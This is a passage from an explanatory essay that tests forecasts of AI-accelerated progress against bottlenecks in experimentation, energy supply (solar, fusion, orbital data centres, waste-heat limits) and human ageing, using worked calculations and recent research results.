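Most large projects face more than one of these obstacles. Fusion power, for example, needs both better ideas and expensive machines to test them. A good idea can also shorten the testing. A biologist who invents a reliable test on cells in a dish may no longer need a slow experiment on animals.

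Greater intelligence helps forecast unpredictable systems, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten doublings, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years begin when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and companies can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. These copies would plan experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out, as a senior scientist directs students.

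His forecast rests on the claim that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries were possible years before anyone made them, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

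This evidence is suggestive, but it allows other explanations. Scientists who have made one major discovery also attract more money and better colleagues, which helps them make the next. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a bacterial immune system about 25 years after they first noticed the system. But biologists did not confirm by experiment that it was an immune system until 2007, and the editing tool followed about five years later. For most of the delay, they lacked evidence of what the system did. Cleverer biologists would still have needed to run the decisive experiment, though they might have run it sooner.

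Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one, although both could mean progress a hundred times faster than today's. He treats them differently because some experiments must follow one another. A chain of twelve month-long experiments takes a year, however many laboratories are available. Over ten years, such delays matter less because thousands of chains can run in parallel and finish.

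### What faster thinking does to a whole project

Suppose a project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half spent testing and building. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the five years of thinking shrink to 18 days, but testing and building still take five years, so the project runs about twice as fast. If thinking originally took nine of the ten years, the project runs about nine times as fast.

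The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that people spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
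| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the top two rows, making the AI another ten times faster hardly changes the result. Even a superintelligence that thought infinitely fast would need five years for the half-and-half project.

The formula assumes that testing takes as long as before, but Amodei's forecast requires it to take less time. If the AI chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, testing in the ten-year project falls from five years to two and a half, and the project runs 3.9 times as fast. If robots also halve the time each experiment takes, it runs 7.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require testing to take only about 11 months. Amodei's forecast therefore depends less on how fast AI can think than on how many experiments it can avoid and how much it can shorten the rest.

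### Mathematics, where checking is quick

Mathematics is close to pure thinking, and AI progress there in 2026 was faster than almost anyone expected. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Li and colleagues, the proof shows that the equations for a flowing fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof did not settle the case without such a force.

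On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the company also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regarded as a step towards proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

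The full Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was solved next, on 20 November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

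Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people ran the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement it proved matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it down. Several separately written programs then checked the logic, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false argument.

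When proofs can be checked quickly, an AI can make a million attempts and keep the one that works, and the failures use only computing time. Checking also catches mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Only some of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, and a day after the release, the company withdrew three of the 722 because of a sign error.

Even in mathematics, some work still moves at a human pace. Mathematicians expect to spend months finding out how the Riemann proof works and whether its ideas are useful elsewhere. AI can help here too. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has already used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

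These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know how to do. They are much weaker evidence about what it can do in other fields. Understanding AI suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, where an AI can practise on problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

### Laboratories, where the answer takes time

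AI also produced new results in laboratories in 2026, but they were smaller, and people did more of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed recipes for making proteins with machinery taken out of cells, Ginkgo's robots tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next round. This cut production costs by 40%, which is a useful gain, but the task was to improve a known process with a clear number to optimise.

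Designing new proteins is harder. TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* reports that two Claude models tried to design proteins that attach to 15 biological targets, and succeeded for 14. The models used specialised software to produce 1,320 designs, improving the candidates over several rounds. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. An AI that succeeds this often could save many rounds of trial and error, although a protein that attaches to its target is still a long way from being a medicine.

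The chemistry company Molecule.one and Google provided the clearest record of how long each step takes. Starting on 2 October, they asked Google's Gemini model and Molecule.one's own AI platform to find a reaction that joins two common molecular parts by removing a nitrogen atom between them. According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, the AI systems suggested an idea within three days and later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists corrected the plan.

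Most of those experiments failed because two ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One test without the troublesome ingredient worked, and 37 of the 96 attempts in the next series succeeded. By 1 November the team had confirmed that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials. Inc. Russia reports that the reaction yielded 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

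Faster AI would have done little to shorten the 31-day project that produced the new reaction. The idea and the plan took just over three days. If the AI had produced both instantly, the project would still have taken about 28 days, a speed-up of 1.1 times. Better judgement about experiments would probably have saved much more time, because noticing the incompatible ingredients in advance would have let the team skip most of the first series.

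AI systems are still unreliable at that kind of judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. Reviewers used criteria based on the laboratory's actual decisions, and the best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of them. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, which suggests that the agents had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The test may be slightly unfair, since a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one.

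Agents do better when somebody has already narrowed the choice. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose which chemical samples to measure from a fixed set, using stored results in place of a live laboratory. The agent reached the best reaction at about the seventh measurement, while a random order needed 14.5 on average. That is the halving in the ten-year example above, although random choice is a weak baseline.

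Hur and Lee (2026) report in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* that in 2025 Gupta and colleagues secretly shuffled the experimental results they gave AI agents. The agents went on choosing the same experiments because they were relying on prior knowledge and learning nothing from the results. Newer agents may have overcome this fault, but anyone claiming that AI learns from its experiments should run such a test.

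Robots can increase the number of experiments more easily than AI can improve the choice of experiments. A robot scientist called Adam can start up to 1,000 biology experiments a day, while a person usually manages a few, according to *Infrastructure First* (2026). But if yeast needs two days to grow, Adam has to wait two days for the results, however many samples it starts. Robots also break down, and Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to repair them.

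### Can simulation remove the wait?

A commenter on Kelly's essay objected that scientists increasingly experiment on computer models, so experimenting becomes a form of thinking. This already works well where people know the relevant equations and can solve them. Aircraft designers, for example, test thousands of wing shapes on computers before building one.

Kelly had anticipated the objection, and replied that scientists must still check the model against the real process, which takes as long as it takes in nature. How much checking they need to do depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate materials work, and a model classifies 95% of candidates correctly. It will pick out about 9 or 10 of the good ones, along with about 500 bad ones. The laboratory still has to test about 510 materials, instead of 10,000.

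A simulation that is right 99.9% of the time would leave only about 20 materials to test. But scientists would need about 3,000 real tests without an error to be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand. They can reuse a proven simulation many times, so the testing may be well worth the effort. It is least likely to be worthwhile for a new kind of material or organism, because nobody has test results for something that doesn't exist yet.

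Hur and Lee propose a more modest shortcut, in which an AI predicts the result of a slow measurement from a quick one and requests the slow one only when the prediction is uncertain. For example, a quick hardness test can often predict how much pulling force a metal will withstand. The prediction fails if the metal contains hidden pores, which weaken it without changing its surface hardness. Hur and Lee have not yet measured how much time their method saves.

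Other researchers are building simulated copies of whole laboratories to test AI scientists. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) creates these "twins" from the notebooks and raw data of real laboratories. When an AI requests an experiment that the laboratory once performed, the twin returns the recorded result. This is a good way to compare AI systems cheaply, but records of past experiments can't reliably supply a result that nobody has observed.

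### Could robots build the rest?

If testing and building are slow because there are too few laboratories, factories and workers, robots that build more robots could remove the shortage. *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions that powerful AI could in theory design robots and equipment for its own use, and Altman expects robots to build other robots. If a million capable robots, together with the mines, power stations and factories that support them, could build a copy of the whole system, and each copy could do the same, the total would grow exponentially.

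| Time needed to build a copy | Robots after 10 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 1 billion |
| 2 years | 32 million |
| 5 years | 4 million |

The result depends almost entirely on the copying time, which depends on the slowest necessary part. If a robot factory takes six months to build but the factory that makes its chips takes four years, the system can't double every six months for long. If the robots can make everything except one component, and people supply that component at a fixed rate, growth changes from exponential to linear.

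Nobody has built a robot industry that can reproduce itself, and robots still can't do much of the physical work that people do. The idea breaks no known physical law, since people and their industries already reproduce themselves, though slowly. Such an industry would be most useful where progress depends on quantity. It could supply a million laboratories instead of a thousand, but an experiment that requires growing yeast would still have to wait just as long for the yeast to grow.

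### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Even a working invention changes little until people adopt it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They object to the belief that superintelligence will override the organisations, rules and habits that slow new technology, and cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of this belief.

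A new technology can take decades to produce its largest gains. American power companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, but factories saw the largest gains from it only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories and new habits.

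Kapoor and his co-authors don't treat these delays as permanent. They criticise people who merely point out that drug trials take years, without asking how to make testing faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging case: an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review, although only for a workshop at a major AI conference.

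This criticism does not quite fit Amodei, who lists human constraints among his five limits. The disagreement is about how quickly people and AI can remove them. Amodei expects these limits to dominate at first, then weaken as AI invents faster experimental methods, helps build better instruments and improves the rules for testing. A government could also attract researchers by adopting lighter rules, and its rivals might feel they had to follow.

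People who expect explosive growth can also argue that AI would supply labour as well as ideas. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and perhaps a way to manufacture goods atom by atom. A new company staffed mostly by AI would have no established practices to change and wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise. If it also had capable robots, it would depend much less on human workers and suppliers.

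This is a good answer to anyone who treats today's organisations as fixed, but the new company would still face delays. It would need land, permits, electricity and customers, and its first robots would have to come from existing factories. The reply is more convincing over decades, when AI would have time to remove one delay after another, than over the first few years, where popular forecasts place most of the breakthroughs.

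## Could AI solve the energy problem?

AI could help people build a clean energy supply sooner and make energy cheaper, but it could not make energy on Earth unlimited. Solar panels and batteries already work and mostly need grid connections, permits and time. Fusion still needs years of testing. Even with both, energy use on Earth would have a physical limit, because almost all the energy people use turns into heat.

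Altman expects energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity as machines take over building data centres. Kurzweil has forecast since the 2000s that solar power will become the dominant energy source. Musk wants to put AI's computers in orbit, where the sun almost always shines. He is dismissive of fusion and, according to Stellar Moments' podcast summary *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026), compared building reactors on Earth to having "a tiny ice cube maker in the Antarctic".

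These men promise different things. A clean supply at today's scale would replace the fossil fuels in the roughly 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) that people use on average. Abundance in Altman's sense requires far cheaper energy, perhaps at a tenth of today's price. In the boldest versions of the singularity story, energy has no practical limit.

### Solar panels and batteries

Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of building a solar plant fell by 87%, the cost of its electricity fell by 90% to $44 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%. These figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), as reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*. Dardour and Zamora (2026) found that large batteries became almost 30% cheaper again in 2025, and that the best sites combining solar with storage could supply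 power around the clock for less than $85 per MWh. Solar electricity got no cheaper that year, according to *Renewable power generation costs 2025*.

Engineers describe such falls in cost with a learning curve, in which the cost drops by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles. The world had about 40 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of solar capacity in 2010 and about 2,000 GW in 2024. That is about 5.6 doublings, so an 87% fall in cost works out to about 30% per doubling.

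At that rate, solar plants would cost a tenth as much after another 6.5 doublings, when the world had 88 times today's 3 TW of panels. Because of night and cloud, panels produce on average only about 12% of their peak power, so these would supply about 32 TW. Solar power would therefore become ten times cheaper only after people had built enough of it to replace every other source of energy. AI might lower the cost sooner through cheaper materials or robot installers. It can't do much by improving efficiency, because good panels already convert more than a fifth of the sunlight they receive, so no design could produce five times as much power from the same light.

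Kurzweil's solar forecast failed because he overestimated how much of the world's energy solar supplied at the start. In 2008 he said that solar output was doubling every two years, and would therefore grow a thousandfold and meet all the world's energy needs in twenty years. He was nearly right about the pace. Output was about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2008, and BalticWind.EU's *Global solar hit a record 664 GW in 2025* puts it at 2,778 TWh in 2025, so it doubled every 2.2 years. But a thousand times the 2008 output is only 12,000 TWh. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume.

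Growth in solar installations is now slowing as well. SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2026) puts the world's 2025 installations at a record 664 GW, but annual growth fell from 85% in 2023 to 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The industry forecasts 612 GW for 2026, which would be the first decline in more than twenty years. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025* attributes the expected decline mainly to policy changes in China, which installs more than half of the world's panels.

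SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* also cuts its forecast for total global solar capacity in 2030 from 7.1 TW to 6.6 TW. Its reasons include crowded grids, too little storage and slow permits, none of which is a gap in scientific knowledge. Materials can be a constraint too, because a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for transformers and power electronics.

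Solar farms averaging 20 watts per square metre could supply 20 TW from about a million square kilometres, an area the size of Egypt, so land is not the main obstacle. At the 2025 rate of installation, building them would take 250 years, but panels last only about thirty. Installation would have to be roughly eight times faster to finish before the first panels wore out, or perhaps four times faster if electric cars and heat pumps halved energy demand. Capable robots would help a great deal if they existed in large numbers. Software can already push more power through existing power lines, but a new line still needs the consent of landowners and officials.

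### Fusion

A fusion power station would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Most designs use two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and heat them to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature the hydrogen is a plasma, a gas in which electrons have separated from their nuclei. The most developed type of machine, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber.

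Physicists measure progress in fusion by Q, the energy the fuel releases divided by the energy that heats it. So far only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has achieved a Q above 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). When it first did so, in December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fuel released.

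A fusion power station would have to produce more electricity than it consumed, and keep doing so for months. It would also need tritium. A plant producing 1 GW of fusion heat would burn about 55 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium, and nobody has done that on the scale required. The reaction also releases fast neutrons that gradually damage the walls. A very intelligent AI could suggest better wall materials, but somebody would still have to bombard them with neutrons to see how they aged.

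In fusion research, AI has helped most with controlling the plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center tested a neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. After training by trial and error in a simulator, the network controlled the machine's 19 magnetic coils, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in a range of shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. Engineers normally design several controllers to shape the plasma and retune them for each new shape.

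Two years later, a Princeton-led team worked on a more dangerous problem, tearing instabilities, at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, and the plasma can escape. The team trained a neural network on past runs to estimate the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a second AI system adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep that risk low. The plasma remained stable, while a comparable run under conventional control developed an instability.

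Both experiments lasted seconds and involved a task that an AI can learn from simulations or thousands of old recordings. An AI has much less to learn from on tritium supply and wall damage. SPARC, the leading private project, has benefited more from a superconducting tape than from AI. Its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), uses the tape to make magnets with much stronger fields. In a tokamak, the fusion power from a given volume can rise with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field can produce up to 16 times as much power.

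SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote in August that SPARC would start within months and that it was designed to reach a Q above 10. The table also includes two projects with dates their developers set earlier: Helion, an American company with a contract to supply Microsoft, and ITER, a very large international tokamak in France.

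| Project | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Switch on, then reach a Q above 1 | Start by 2027 |
| Helion | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 |
| ARC, the successor to SPARC | 400-megawatt power station in Virginia | 2030s |
| China's national programme | Industrial prototype | 2035 |
| ITER | First research, then deuterium–tritium fuel | 2034, then 2039 |

Fusion is unlikely to make energy abundant in the 2030s, even if every project meets these dates. A few working plants would supply a tiny share of 20 TW, and ARC would have to operate for a while before anyone knew how reliable it was.

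Working fusion might not be cheap either. Fuel is a small part of the cost of today's nuclear power, which is expensive because the plants are, so fusion's plentiful fuel would not guarantee cheap electricity. CFS's marketing chief has nonetheless promised "limitless, unlimited energy", in the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase that Altman now applies to intelligence. Fusion will also have to compete with round-the-clock solar power, whose cost IRENA expects to fall by about another 30% by 2030, to about $60 per MWh at the best sites, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*.

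### Does AI save more energy than it uses?

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Even so, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the tenfold gain applied to all their work, they must have done about fifteen times as much work as in 2024.

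AI use is also shifting toward tasks that need more energy. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a second. Agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, or 3% of the energy that consumers and firms use, and nearly four times the 950 TWh of electricity that all data centres are likely to need in 2030. However, the 950 TWh is a central projection, while the saving is what firms could achieve if they overcame obstacles such as poor data and a lack of digital skills.

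AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. The IEA puts this effect at 1–4% of world energy demand in 2035, enough to cancel most or all of the saving. It expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

In the short term, the AI boom is adding to demand for fossil fuel, because companies want power faster than grids can connect them. American developers are planning their own gas-fired plants, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power may be running by 2030. These projects face delays too, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up.

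### Computing in orbit

Musk proposes to avoid the queues by putting AI computing in orbit. A solar panel in the right orbit gets nearly constant sunlight and produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. When SpaceX bought his AI company in February 2026, Musk calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton powering 100 kilowatts of computing, would add 100 GW of computing capacity a year. Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

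The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for data-centre satellites, on 25 November. SpaceX may launch up to a million satellites, compared with the roughly 17,000 now in orbit (Donovan, *SpaceX gets approval to deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*). Its licence requires the first to be working by 2033 and all of them by 2040 (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions*, 2026). Musk hopes to begin in the third quarter of 2027 (UA.News, *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

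A million tons a year is more than 300 times the roughly 3,000 tons that Musk says rockets carried to orbit in 2025. The cost depends mostly on whether SpaceX can make Starship, its new rocket, fully reusable. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compares the five-year cost of 1 GW of computing on the ground and in orbit.

| Where the computers are | Launch cost per kilogram | Cost over five years |
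|---|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| In orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, with lighter equipment | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, with much lighter equipment | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought thinks $100 is possible within three to five years if Starship's development goes well, but doubts that orbit will have a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. The consultancy BCG (2026) estimates that orbital data centres would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground, and expects them to remain uncompetitive on cost even after realistic improvements.

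In theory, cooling is a smaller problem than critics often suppose. Satellites have to radiate their heat because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, warns that nobody has proved such cooling at the required scale. Forethought calculates that radiators would make up only 2–5% of the total cost. It considers repairs a bigger problem, since nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and assumes that each satellite network would lose 9% of its computing power a year.

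Altman's claim about the price of intelligence depends more on cheaper chips and buildings than on cheaper electricity. By the same figures, chips and related equipment account for $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion that a gigawatt on the ground costs. Running it for five years takes 43.8 million MWh, which would cost $1.9 billion at the average price of solar electricity, so free electricity would reduce the bill by about 5%. For intelligence to cost little more than the electricity needed to produce it, the chips and buildings would have to become almost free, and Altman is counting on automated factories to achieve that.

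### How long could energy use keep growing?

The Earth intercepts about 174,000 TW of sunlight, 8,700 times what people use. This looks unlimited, but steady growth would use it up surprisingly soon. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to reach a limit L (in TW) is:

years = ln(L ÷ 20) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The physicist Tom Murphy popularised this calculation with a growth rate of 2.3%, which he chose because it means roughly a tenfold increase per century. At that rate, in about 400 years people would be using energy as fast as the Earth receives it from the Sun. If energy use doubled every year, as it might in a scenario with self-copying robots, they would reach that level in 13 years.

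| Limit | Power | Growth of 2.3% a year | Growth of 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 1 °C | 1,700 TW | 195 years | 47 years | 6 years |
| All the sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 174,000 TW | 399 years | 95 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | 1,345 years | 321 years | 44 years |

Waste heat is the first limit on energy use that matters. Nearly all the energy that cars, lamps and computers use ends up heating their surroundings. The 20 TW that people use today warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree, because the Earth already absorbs some 122,000 TW from the Sun. The planet radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. By that rule, ignoring changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, adding 1,700 TW to today's total would raise the average surface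 temperature by about 1 °C, and adding 174,000 TW would raise it from 15 °C to about 86 °C.

Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, since most of the light they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Fusion and power beamed down from satellites would both add heat. The heat from fusion, the energy source people most often call limitless, would make the planet uninhabitable long before the fuel ran out.

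Energy use on Earth can't grow for ever, and a superintelligence couldn't change that unless physicists are badly wrong about heat. This limit doesn't threaten a clean supply at today's scale, or even one ten times larger. It also doesn't mean economies must stop growing, because people can get more value from the same energy.

### A swarm around the Sun

People could exceed the Earth's limit only by using the energy somewhere else. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with orbiting collectors, now called a Dyson swarm. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their energy use, and his second type uses the whole output of its star. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) summarises an application in which SpaceX described its satellites as a "first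 step" towards that level.

SpaceX's Starmind satellites would be a very small step towards capturing the Sun's full output. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite is 70 to 75 metres across and has up to 250 kilowatts of solar power. A million of them would produce up to 250 GW, about 1% of the power people use now. The Sun's output is about 1.5 million billion times that of the whole constellation.

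A full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collectors. If each square metre weighed a kilogram, the swarm would weigh about 85% as much as the planet Mercury. If the collectors were a thousand times lighter, the largest asteroid, Ceres, would have more than enough mass to supply the material. Launching the heavier swarm from Earth by rocket, at Musk's million tons a year, would take about 280 trillion years, so machines would have to mine the material in space and build the collectors there.

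Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is 2.8 billion years of humanity's present energy use but only 80 minutes of the Sun's output. The builders would therefore have to start small and use the energy from the first collectors to make more. If they began with as much power as the whole of Starmind and doubled it every year, they would capture the Sun's entire output in about 50 years. If they doubled it every five years, they would need about 250. No known law of physics forbids such a project, but nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

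## Could AI end ageing and death?

AI could plausibly help people stay healthy for longer, and no known law of nature forces people to age as fast as they do. But nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. For the popular forecasts to come true on time, death rates would soon have to fall more than five times as fast as they have in recent decades. Even if ageing ended completely, people could still die of other causes.

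The popular story confuses three promises. With a longer healthy life, people would get cancer, heart disease and dementia later or not at all, but would still grow old. With an end to ageing, a person's chance of dying would stop rising with age. With immortality, nobody would have to die of anything. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who wrote that people without disease or ageing would be "medically immortal" but could still be killed.

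### The dated promises

Kurzweil has moved his forecast for longevity escape velocity, when a year of progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy, from 2029 to 2032. He estimates that a year of progress now adds about five months, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?*, and he relies on AI to supply the other seven. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes his prediction that computers will generate and test millions of possible treatments, and that trials will use "simulated humans" by 2030. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports that he accepts accidents, violence and infections would still kill people.

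His 2024 book adds two later stages. In the 2030s, tiny medical robots would repair the body from inside, and in the 2040s people would make digital backups of their minds.

Hassabis said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help to end all disease within about ten years. Amodei forecasts that AI will compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and he expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 in that time. He thinks this would continue an existing trend, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He also points out that some drugs lengthen rats' lives by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years.

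### How much life does a medical advance add?

From about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this kind of pattern in 1825, and it holds fairly well until very old age. If the risk at 35 is 1 in 1,000, which is about right for a rich country, the rule is:

yearly risk at age x = 0.1% × 2^((x − 35) / 8)

The risk is 0.2% at 43, 0.4% at 51 and 6.4% at 83. Half of the people who reach 35 live past 82.

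If medicine halved the risk of dying at every age, an 83-year-old would have the risk that a 75-year-old has today, so people would live only about eight years longer. The table applies the same calculation to other reductions.

| Cut in the risk of dying at every age | Years of life added |
|---|---|
| 25% (roughly, a cure for all cancer) | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

A cure for cancer would add so little because most people who die of cancer are old, and many of those it saved would soon die of something else. If the end of disease that Hassabis describes cut deaths by 90%, life expectancy in the healthiest countries would rise to about 110.

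Amodei's figure of 150 is about 70 years above life expectancy in a typical rich country. To add 70 years without slowing ageing, medicine would have to make death about 430 times less likely at every age. Slowing ageing, which makes the risk of death rise, would achieve much more. If people aged at half speed from 35, so that their risk doubled every 16 years, half of them would live past 114. For half to reach 150, they would have to age at slightly less than a third of the present speed. Many researchers therefore want to treat ageing itself, as well as the diseases it brings.

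### What would escape velocity require?

The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea of escape velocity. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he compares an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff with a jet pack. Weak thrust only postpones the landing, but enough thrust carries the person further and further from the ground.

Under the eight-year rule, a person's risk of dying rises by 9.1% with each year of age. Death rates at every age must fall by 8.3% a year to cancel that rise, since 1 ÷ 1.091 is 0.917. De Grey used a slightly steeper rule and put the figure at about 10%.

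*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent record for comparison. It covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people, and stops at 2019 to exclude the pandemic. The table shows the average yearly fall in the chance of dying within each age range.

| Age range | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
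|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A fall of 1.5% a year, which is typical of these figures, adds about two months of life per year. To reach 8.3% a year by 2032, the pace of the fall would have to double about every two and a half years from now. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the fall slowed sharply at ages 55 to 74, and its pace changed little at other ages.

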